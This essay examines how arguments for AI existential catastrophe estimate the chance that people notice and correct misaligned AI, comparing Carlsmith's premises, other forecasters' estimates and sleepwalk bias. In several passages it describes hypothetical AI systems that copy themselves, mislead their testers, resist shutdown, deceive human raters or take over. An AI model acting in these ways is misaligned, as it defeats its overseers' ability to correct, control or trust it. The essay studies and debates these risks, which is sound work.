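# How arguments about AI catastrophe handle the chance that people notice the problem and fix it

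## What is the correction step in an argument for AI catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do humanity permanent harm, including extinction. Their arguments usually follow the same steps: companies build very capable systems, some of those systems pursue aims that nobody intended, those systems gain power by doing so, and people fail to stop them in time. The last step is a failure of correction. Correction means people noticing that an AI system is acting against their intentions and stopping it, or removing the cause, before the harm is permanent. Some writers give that failure its own probability, while others include it in a broader step, where a reader can easily miss it.

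### Splitting a risk into steps

A risk decomposition splits an argument that something bad will happen into steps and gives each step a probability. For example, suppose that in any one year there is a 20% chance that a cook falls asleep with a pan on the stove, a 10% chance that the pan then catches fire, and a 50% chance that nobody puts the fire out before it destroys the house. The chance of losing the house this way is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1% a year.

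The 10% and the 50% are conditional probabilities, meaning each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. This matters because a household might put out nineteen in twenty kitchen fires when somebody is at the stove, but the 50% applies to fires that start because the cook is asleep.

The last step in this example, the claim that correction fails, is the correction premise. A smoke alarm changes only that step and leaves the cook as drowsy as before. If the alarm cuts the chance that correction fails from 50% to 5%, the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.1%.

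### What there is to correct

Loosely speaking, an AI system is aligned when it behaves as its designers intend. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defines misalignment more narrowly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He calls behaviour misaligned only when it is unintended and the fault lies in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price has failed, but it is not misaligned in this sense, because its objective is the one its designers intended. Carlsmith compares the two kinds of failure to an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

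Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend. The system might copy itself to other computers, acquire money, mislead the people who test it or resist their attempts to shut it down. Plenty of misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a program that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. That could do serious harm, but the program is not trying to take control of the grid from its operators.

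The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has an incentive to acquire it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. His doubt is about whether the danger arises, which is a separate question from whether people could deal with it.

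If the danger does arise, a capable system with the wrong objectives would work against the people trying to contain it, which makes it different from an ordinary accident. Carlsmith observes that radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to contain but is not trying to spread.

He describes correction as people noticing the unintended power-seeking and preventing the system from getting or keeping power. This would be easy in some cases, such as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and very hard in others, such as when a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Stopping one system also doesn't ensure that the next will behave differently, so he thinks an adequate response would probably have to address the underlying causes, such as the difficulty of building aligned systems and the strong incentives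 to use risky ones.

The chain ends in an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, and he thinks it very probable that permanently and unintentionally losing power to AI systems would too, even if people survived.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the years up to 2070 and concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would help those plans. Thorstad still treated the argument as a leading formulation in 2026. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the last column gives the running product.

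| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
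| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so it is unclear whether he had become more pessimistic about the technology or about the people handling it.

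The fifth premise is the main correction premise, and the chapter leading up to it is titled "Correction". By this point, the argument assumes that misaligned AI systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The premise is that humanity then fails to keep or recover control. He gave this a probability of 40%, so he thought it more likely than not that humanity would succeed. Multiplied out, his numbers give a probability of about 8% that misaligned systems do damage on that scale and humanity still keeps or recovers control, and 5.4% that they do such damage and humanity does not.

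He explains the figure by noting that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of the loss of all human power, especially if AI capabilities grow slowly enough for people to react. But a world that has allowed that much damage is already doing badly, and he thinks it "far from certain" that such a world would fix the problem.

The other 60% includes more than the chance that people step in. Power-seeking could also stall because the systems lack enough computing power, money or hacking skill, or because rival AI systems get in their way. Some of the human response also falls under premise 4, because the 35% chance he gives that premise of being false includes the chance that people learn from earlier, smaller failures.

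An author chooses how to divide the argument into premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith reworks the same argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. In that version, a single premise covers the steps from the deployment of misaligned systems to existential catastrophe, so correction has no separate probability for a reader to dispute.

Long chains have a weakness of their own, which he acknowledges: people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true. With correction the likely error is easy to describe. Somebody asked for the chance that humanity regains control may picture today's institutions on a normal day, when the fifth premise concerns institutions that have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. It is the sleeping cook again. (The bias could run the other way too, if a disaster on that scale would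 frighten governments into doing things that look impossible now.)

### Shutting it down as a separate stage

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog cut the chain differently in 2025. The occasion was a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone. The blogger replied with five things that could block that outcome, giving each a probability on the assumption that the others had not worked out:

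- a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents;
- a 70% chance that training by roughly today's methods is enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment;
- a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment with better methods, if today's are not enough;
- a 60% chance that people shut the AI down after a near miss, such as a failed attempt to take over;
- a 20% chance that the AI could not kill or disempower everyone anyway.

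Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so the calculation multiplies their chances of failure: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%. The blogger calls this a rosy optimist's view and still finds the number appalling.

The fourth stage is an explicit correction premise. The blogger splits Carlsmith's single premise in two, asking first whether people would act and then whether the AI could win if they did not. Multiplying the chance that people don't act (0.4) by the chance that the AI could then win (0.8) gives 32%, which is not far from Carlsmith's 40%. So most of the difference between the blogger's 2.6% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from the earlier steps, where the blogger is more hopeful about alignment. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's 40% applies after a trillion dollars of damage, while the blogger starts from a near miss that might do almost none. The blogger's stages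 also lack Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

### How far the total moves

Both writers put the chance that this step goes badly at 40%. The table varies that estimate and keeps their others fixed.

| Chance that correction fails | Total with Carlsmith's other numbers | Total with Bentham's Bulldog's other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 40% (as published) | 5.1% | 2.6% |
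| 60% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 12.8% | 6.5% |

The total changes in proportion to the correction step, as it would for any factor in a product. Raising that step from 40% to 100%, which means correction is certain to fail, multiplies either total by only two and a half, because the earlier steps still have to happen. Greater confidence in correction can push the total all the way toward zero. A reader who accepted the rest of Carlsmith's numbers but saw a 95% chance that the trouble would stop short of disempowerment would end up at about 0.6%.

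People who have thought hard about the subject disagree widely about the fifth premise. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and Carlsmith (2021) collected them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the premise 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 95%. Changing only this premise in Carlsmith's calculation gives a total risk of 2.6% with Aschenbrenner's figure and 12.2% with Kokotajlo's, a nearly fivefold difference. The two reviewers' own totals were 0.5% and 65%, a 130-fold difference. Their disagreement about this premise therefore accounts for only a modest part of their disagreement about the risk. They also differed over how soon such systems would arrive and how hard they would be to align.

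Small differences in the estimates matter less. Later in the same review, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds of a shutdown at about even, while the list of stages gives 60%. Using 50% would raise the total from 2.6% to 3.2%, a change well within the uncertainty of the other stages. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high guesses for the premises, and he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly.

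Holding everything else fixed is also somewhat artificial, because a society good enough at correcting problems to justify a 10% in the first column would presumably be better than most at preventing the damage that comes before correction.

Putting a fixed number on this step is also hard because publishing an estimate can change the probability. Whether people correct a dangerous system depends on what engineers, executives, officials and voters do once they believe there is a danger, and some of them read forecasts. If enough of them believed there was a 30% chance that correction would fail, they might take precautions that made 30% too high. An estimate of 1% might persuade them to skip precautions that the forecaster had counted on. The difficulty of building an aligned system depends largely on facts about the technology, which a published estimate doesn't change.

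The people who might help fix the problem include those forecasting it. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. In the same post, he explained why he was joining Anthropic, one of the companies building AI, where he would help design the character of its Claude models and the document that specifies how they should behave. He also supported coordinated limits to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. Either his work or the limits, if successful, would lower the probability he gave.

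## What does an estimate of AI risk assume about future safety effort?

An estimate of AI risk depends partly on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. When Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe in the double digits in 2025, he was presumably allowing for work like his own at Anthropic and for any limits governments might agree on. If so, he gave an all-things-considered estimate, which accounts for whatever people are likely to do about the danger. A no-added-effort estimate instead assumes that safety effort stays at some stated baseline. Anyone who thinks safety effort does some good should give a higher number for the no-added-effort estimate.

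Forecasters often don't state what their estimates assume about future safety effort. P(doom) is slang in the field for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) introduces its survey of 111 AI experts by citing estimates of 99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The paper reports both numbers without any assumption about future safety effort.

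The survey questions leave the assumption open too. In the answers, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Some of that fifth may think that even a small risk deserves concern. But others may hold that the risk is small *because* researchers worry about it, and on the question about overstated risks they would give the same answer as somebody who thinks the technology is harmless. (Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the profession at large.)

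### What "no additional effort" can mean

The phrase sounds like a single baseline, but it can mean at least five.

| Baseline | What stays fixed | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Today's spending, frozen | The money, staff and computing power that go into safety | What those people discover, what companies do with it, the law |
| Today's trend, continued | The rate at which that effort grows | The amount of effort, which keeps rising |
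| Today's laws, frozen | Statutes, regulations and treaties | Research, voluntary caution by companies, public opinion |
| No further work by one community | That community's research and advocacy, at zero | Everything that everyone else does |
| No specific countermeasures | The absence of measures aimed at one particular failure | Ordinary safety work, and how capable AI becomes |

The gap between holding safety effort at today's level and letting it keep growing at its current rate widens with time. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and their number grows by 25% a year. After ten years there would be about 9,300 of them, rather than the 1,000 there would be if the number stayed fixed. A forecaster who talks about "the current trajectory" could mean either. Even holding effort constant is ambiguous. If AI companies grow tenfold while the number of safety researchers stays at 1,000,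 the researchers' share of the industry falls to a tenth of what it was.

Under a baseline that freezes the law, a forecaster who is counting on a treaty would raise their risk estimate a lot, while one who expects most of the caution to come from companies would barely raise it. It is also awkward to decide whether the frozen law includes laws that have passed but not yet taken effect.

If an estimate from 2020 assumes that safety effort stays at "today's" level, it also matters that this means the level of 2020, which the world has long since exceeded. The estimate is now about what would have happened if effort had stayed at that level, so nobody can check it by waiting to see what happens.

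### What named forecasters hold fixed

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, and he was unusually clear about what he assumed. His estimates allow for people taking the risks seriously and making substantial efforts to reduce them. He contrasts this with the common "business as usual" assumption that concern and resources will stay where they are today. On that assumption, his figures would have been "substantially higher", and he thought they would have misled readers about the actual chance of a catastrophe.

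He comes closest to giving a business-as-usual number in that passage when he suggests that humanity was heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and will probably remove one before it is time to pull the trigger. With a six-chamber revolver, that lowers the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, which is his total for all existential risks over the century. The 1 in 3 therefore covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and everything else along with AI, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his figure for AI. If human effort halves the AI risk as it halves the total, the business-as-usual risk from AI would be about 1 in 5, but that is an extrapolation from a metaphor.

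Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is imprecise in other ways. The blogger MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes people deliberately misusing AI, or AI systems that upset the balance between nuclear powers. Ord also wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size is larger than the twofold difference that comes from the assumption about future safety effort, so two forecasters' figures can easily differ by a factor of two even if they make the same assumption.

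Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the risk from misaligned AI both with and without work by longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the long-run future. In an online exchange after Ord's book came out, he put the risk at about 1 in 10 if longtermists did nothing and about 1 in 20 with the work he expected them to do. He called the numbers made up, especially the second. He also thought he should perhaps add about five percentage points to the first and four to the second to allow for a possible sudden jump in AI capabilities.

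Even without longtermists, most of the human response would remain. Shah reasoned that a decision as important as developing powerful AI draws in many groups, that together they raise most of the relevant considerations, and that this leads to a high level of caution. His 1 in 10 excludes longtermists' efforts, while Ord's 1 in 10 includes them. Ord's estimate is therefore better compared with Shah's 1 in 20 (or about 1 in 11, after the adjustment for sudden jumps).

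Shah also reported that Ord preferred an estimate with no condition because it is usually unclear exactly what the condition is. The five baselines above somewhat support Ord's point. But he apparently liked "without action from longtermists" as a condition precise enough to use.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, stated the condition for her prediction in the title of a 2022 post, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. In her scenario, companies race to train powerful systems and do ordinary safety work, such as training a system out of bad behaviour that they observe. They lack specific countermeasures against a system that learns to earn good ratings by deceiving the people who rate it. Someone can agree that takeover is likely under those conditions and still expect things to go well, if they think companies will develop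 and use such countermeasures.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a conditional claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the first half of the title states the condition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an essay they co-wrote, explains what "it" is. The essay predicts human extinction if anybody builds superintelligence while the field's knowledge and techniques are still close to those of 2025, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. The claim in the book's title therefore holds technical methods fixed but assumes nothing about how likely governments are to act.

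More recent statements are harder to classify, partly because people tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes that sentence for Forbes Australia without any condition. Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano then called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped the true risk was lower because he hoped governments would slow development sharply, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then.

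Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them down. The first estimate must therefore include some chance that developers do slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports both estimates and adds that he was speaking as a private citizen.

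Christiano's 10% and his coin flip cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure only the benefit of slowing down. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is the same each year, and he said that much of the risk lay further out. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) opens with a 50% chance of disaster "if we press ahead as fast as we can", which keeps the condition but leaves out the three years.

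In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He attached no condition to this estimate and didn't say whether it already allowed for future safeguards. Leanne Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces his post in full but introduces the figure as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", which is a different claim. On Maxwell's wording, proper safeguards might remove the danger, whereas Hubinger may have meant the danger that remains after whatever safeguards he expects. The second reading seems more natural, since he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

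The same uncertainty applies to estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50%. He doesn't state an assumption about what people will do in either quotation.

### Combining the conditional figures

A standard rule of probability connects the two kinds of estimate. List the ways people might respond so that exactly one of them will happen, and call each one r. Then:

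P(catastrophe) = Σ P(response r) × P(catastrophe | r)

The vertical bar means "given", and the Σ means adding up the products for all the listed responses. The overall risk is the average of the risks under each response, weighted by how likely each response is. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Response | Chance of this response | Risk of catastrophe given it | Contribution to the total |
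|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| None added | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **11.6%** |

Someone with these beliefs could truthfully put the risk at 30% if people add no effort, or at 11.6% all things considered. Two people who shared these beliefs could seem to disagree just because each quoted a different figure. The case where nobody adds any effort contributes more than half of the 11.6%, although it is the least likely of the three.

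Climate scientists have long made their projections conditional in this way, with separate figures for different paths of greenhouse gas emissions. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord notes that many of the direst predictions assume the highest path, and that the world is now heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Those predictions may still have been right about what would happen if emissions followed the highest path.

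Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does something similar for AI in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Greenblatt describes five levels of effort and estimates the risk of an AI takeover under each. The estimates range from 7% under Plan A, which has the most effort, to 75% under Plan E, where hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, one step better than E, a small team inside a company works on the problem with limited computing power. One person's estimates thus vary about tenfold with the level of effort, and that range includes many of the figures people cite when they disagree about AI risk.

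The likelihood of each response can also change while the risk under that response stays the same. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 people working on AI safety thought a global pause in AI development had only a slim chance. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, they concluded that a pause was more likely than they had expected. Since Alexander thinks survival is most likely under a pause, that change would lower an all-things-considered estimate of the risk even if nobody had learned anything new about how to align an AI system.

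Alexander objects to campaigners who would sacrifice a decent fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. In that fallback, the leading companies use whatever lead they have over less careful rivals for safety research. The invented numbers above show how such a trade can go wrong. Moving one percentage point of probability from the moderate response to the strong one lowers the total risk by 0.08 points. But if doing so also raised the risk under the moderate response from 10% to 12%, by making that response less effective, the total would rise by about a point.

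The formula also helps explain why good news may not change an all-things-considered estimate. By the time of Ord's 2024 talk, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety, and the United States and Britain had set up institutes to work on it. Ord called the change in governments' attitudes amazing, but he saw no clear trend in the overall risk from AI, partly because companies were also racing harder. Even without the race, the new institutes would not necessarily have lowered his estimate of 1 in 10. He had already allowed for people responding when he wrote the book, so only a better response than he expected would lower it.

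### Carlsmith's calculation without a response

Carlsmith's 5.1% is an all-things-considered figure too, because his 65% for premise 4 (misaligned systems do over a trillion dollars of damage) and his 40% for premise 5 (humanity then permanently loses power) both allow for a human response. Suppose that nobody adds any effort, and that these two probabilities rise to 85% and 60%. Those values are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's. With his other numbers unchanged, the product is:

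0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.101

The result is about 10%, twice the published figure. Premise 5 stays well below 100% because the systems might still fail for reasons unrelated to people.

The estimates for the earlier premises would probably change as well. Premise 3 says that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Whether this is true depends partly on how much alignment research people do. Raising its probability from 40% to 55% would bring the total to about 14%. Regulation could also weaken the incentives in premise 2, so assuming that the law stays the same might raise that premise's probability too.

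In 2022, Carlsmith raised his own total to above 10%. A reader who sees only "about 10%" therefore can't tell whether it describes his original beliefs with the human response left out or something near his later beliefs with it included.

### Which figure answers which question

People who want to know what to expect need the all-things-considered figure, 11.6% in the example. It is also the right one to compare with most familiar risks, because the statistics for those already include the effects of what people do about them. For instance, the death rate from house fires reflects the work of fire brigades. A forecaster who used the 30% here would be ignoring people's efforts to reduce the risk, an error that the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias.

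The 30% is the better answer to a different question, which is whether the danger is real. In a reply to Bentham's Bulldog's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complains that people confuse the two questions. He calls "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad take and blames the habit of reducing everything to a single vague number. Harms describes the book's position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". The book's main claim is about what happens if people build superintelligence with modern methods, and it recommends that they don't. The chance that they will decide not to is therefore no evidence against the claim.

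Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers show how much depends on this. The blogger's 2.6% allows for the chances that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (which, Harms found when he asked, includes the possibility of a global ban), that researchers find better alignment methods, and that people shut the AI down after a near miss. In all three cases, people avoid building superintelligence with today's methods, so the book's condition never comes true. Without them, what remains is a 30% chance that today's methods lead to catastrophic misalignment and an 80% chance that the AI could then defeat humanity. Multiplied, these come to 24%. (This is rough, because the blogger gave the 80% for a world where the other safeguards had already failed.)

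On the book's own question, then, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is about 24%. That is still far from near certainty, so the disagreement is real, but it is mostly about whether today's training methods work. Harms's complaint doesn't make the 2.6% a mistake, because an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is should include the chance that people stop. But treating the low number as a reason not to stop would be a problem, because the forecast could then change the outcome it predicts.

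The value of extra safety work depends on how much it would change the total risk, which neither the 30% nor the 11.6% figure shows. In the example, a campaign that moved five percentage points of probability from no added response to a moderate one would cut the total by one point, to 10.6%. Moving the same five points from moderate to strong would cut it by only 0.4 points. Research that made the moderate response more effective, lowering the risk under it from 10% to 8%, would also cut the total by one point.

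It would be easy to take the whole gap between 30% and 11.6% as the value of safety work. But the gap measures everything people are likely to do, compared with adding nothing, and one more researcher or donor adds only a little on top. Shah's estimates illustrate the difference. The work he expected from longtermists took his figure from 10% to 5%. Asked what would happen if they did surprisingly much more, he guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, a further drop of only one to 1.7 points. He reasoned that extra effort by longtermists probably would not draw in much extra effort by everyone else, and that each additional bit of research achieves less than the last. (If the work turned out to be very successful, he could see the risk falling to 1 in 1,000.)

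With a world population of about eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a low all-things-considered estimate doesn't make further work pointless. The estimate may be low only because forecasters expect somebody to do that work, just as a town with little measles still needs the vaccine. A high no-added-effort estimate is a weak reason to join in if plenty of other people are about to do the same work anyway, or if nobody knows what would help. Greenblatt considered both how likely his scenarios were and the risk under each, and concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest.

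Calculations like these also assume that the response causes the difference in risk between rows of the table, which may be wrong. Governments are most likely to respond strongly after AI systems have done something alarming, so the worlds with a strong response may be more dangerous to begin with. Similarly, houses that fire engines visit burn down more often than other houses because fire engines go to houses that are already on fire. To estimate how much safety work reduces risk, a forecaster needs to compare the same world with and without that work.

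Ord draws a related distinction between two reasons that estimates of climate risk have fallen. People's actions have kept emissions below business as usual, which reduced the risk. Climate scientists also narrowed the range of warming they consider likely if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming look less likely, although nobody had done anything to the climate. An estimate of AI risk can fall for either reason, but only a fall caused by people's actions shows that their work was worth doing.

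## Do forecasts of AI catastrophe wrongly assume that people will not react?

A forecast of AI catastrophe can be right about the technology but too pessimistic about how people will respond. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) suggested that this mistake is common in predictions about disasters in general. He wrote that people often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a bad outcome, and so expect the world to sleepwalk into disasters that it in fact avoids.

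Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Other writers predicted that the environment would collapse and natural resources would run out. In the 1990s, people feared the year-2000 bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900, and nobody was sure what would then stop working. Programmers spent years fixing the programs. Schubert thinks that most, perhaps all, of these dangers were real, and that determined and inventive work kept them from ending in catastrophe.

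He blames the bias partly on the limits of human reasoning, since extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it. Some evidence from economics fits this explanation. Mei and Wu (2025), in *Thinking about the Economy, Deep or Shallow?*, estimate from a survey that people follow a chain of economic causes for only about 2.6 steps. An AI accident takes more steps than that to produce a safer AI system. The accident alarms voters, voters press legislators, legislators pass a law, and companies change how they train their systems. Somebody who stops after two or three steps would foresee the alarm but miss the change in training. In Mei and Wu's model, though, shallow thinking makes people overreact to some events and underreact to others, so it wouldn't always make forecasts gloomier.

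Another explanation is that people see others as less capable of planning than themselves. In a comment on Karthik Tadepalli's *General equilibrium thinking* (2022), Schubert cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who calls this "younger sibling syndrome". Elster claims that we generally underestimate how much other people change their plans when circumstances change.

Professional training may instead lead forecasters to overestimate the effect of people's reactions. Angeletos and Lian (2017), in *Dampening General Equilibrium*, argue that standard economic models often overstate how strongly an economy adjusts as people respond to one another. A forecaster who builds human reactions into a model of AI risk could make the same mistake and be too hopeful.

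### Warnings that sound like predictions

The other cause Schubert gives is the forecaster's aim, which may be to warn or to predict. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless people act, which makes it close to a no-added-effort estimate. A pure prediction is what the forecaster would bet on, so it is closer to an all-things-considered estimate. Speakers switch between the two, often without noticing, and a sound warning then looks like a prediction that was much too pessimistic.

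Forecasters also have a motive for blurring the two kinds of forecast. "There will probably be a disaster" is harder to ignore than "there will be a disaster if nobody acts", because people expect somebody to act. If enough people take the more alarming forecast seriously, they prevent the disaster and the forecast turns out false, which may be what the forecaster wanted.

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same temptation in climate science. Scientists are usually more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. The post attributes this to a worry that the public might become less concerned and stop pressing for emissions cuts if scientists said how much they expected countries to cut.

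The post treats this as a near-paradox, because publishing a forecast changes the risk it is meant to predict. A commenter replied that an accurate forecast is usually still possible. Suppose that the actual risk is 30% minus half of whatever risk the forecaster announces. Announcing zero leaves the risk at 30%, and announcing 40% cuts it to 10%. Announcing 20% brings it to exactly 20%, so that forecast is correct. As long as the actual risk varies with the announced risk without sudden jumps, at least one figure will still be correct after the forecaster publishes it.

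The accurate figure isn't the one that does the most good, however. In this example, the forecaster who announces 40% is wrong by 30 percentage points and leaves the world half as likely to suffer a catastrophe as the one who truthfully announces 20%. A listener who knows this has some reason to discount alarming figures from people whose job is to raise the alarm. (If every listener did so, the exaggeration would stop working.)

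Schubert called the bias a *pro tanto* reason to worry less about existential risk, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it. He would not be surprised if people who study such risks shared this common bias, but they have thought about the subject a lot and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He also thought it would be dangerous to cut back on efforts to reduce the risk because of the bias, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

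### Disasters that came anyway

A commenter on Schubert's post replied with examples of disasters that people might reasonably have expected somebody to stop. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Hitler's generals went along with the invasion of the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and its crew still launched lifeboats with empty seats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders could tell themselves that the authorities had brought the business cycle under control.

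Schubert asked whether these cases showed the opposite bias or only sleepwalking. The list shows that people sometimes fail to act, which he had never denied. To show a bias toward optimism, one would also need forecasters who had predicted that somebody *would* act. The traders of 2008 come closest, since they were betting on it.

Lists of averted disasters have the matching weakness. Another commenter quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who had proposed a law that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples included the famine that Thomas Malthus predicted, nuclear war and the end of oil. Other commenters disputed these examples. Malthus's warning was conditional, since he said that food would run out if the population grew without limit. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone, so it is hard to credit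 foresight. Some of the other disasters might never have happened anyway.

The year-2000 bug raises the same doubt. Little went wrong when the date changed, but that alone doesn't show whether the repairs prevented a catastrophe or the danger was always small. To find out, someone would have to compare places that made thorough repairs with similar places that made few.

Survivorship also distorts the record. No one survives to record a disaster that kills everyone, so humanity's record of avoiding extinction will always look perfect. Smaller disasters also fade from memory. Overfishing ruined major fisheries and a blight destroyed the chestnut forests of eastern North America, but people who never saw them before the damage don't feel the loss much.

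Carlsmith uses climate change to argue that warnings can fail even when everybody hears them. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. National and international leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. When Carlsmith wrote more than thirty years later, the problem was still unsolved and getting worse. Some of the many parties involved denied or played down the danger, and those who caused the harm suffered little of it. He finds the comparison sobering despite some differences, mainly that AI could do harm more immediately and directly, and that it might be easier to tell who was responsible.

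Both sides of this debate cite climate change, because the response to it has been large but insufficient. Countries have built enough clean energy to leave the highest emissions path, so anyone who expected emissions to follow it was too pessimistic about people. But anyone who expected the world to solve the problem once scientists agreed on it was too optimistic.

Schubert later added five circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

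- the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react;
- people can't easily tell whether it will happen;
- they can see it but have more pressing concerns;
- conflict gets in the way, or each party would rather leave the work to others;
- the problem is technically harder than it first appeared.

He suspected that forecasters don't distinguish enough between disasters that fit this list and those that don't, and so expect a similar amount of sleepwalking in both.

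None of the five applied strongly to the year-2000 bug. Its date was known in advance, each company would suffer from its own unrepaired computers, and programmers knew how to repair them. The five seem to apply much more strongly to AI. Schubert himself named AI as a possible example of a danger that people can't easily observe. Companies and countries are also competing to develop it, and nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system. Even if people overestimate sleepwalking on average, an average that includes the year-2000 bug is a poor guide to AI.

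### What would measure the bias

Another commenter on Schubert's post suggested gathering a representative sample of past warnings to see how they turned out, and added that this would be hard.

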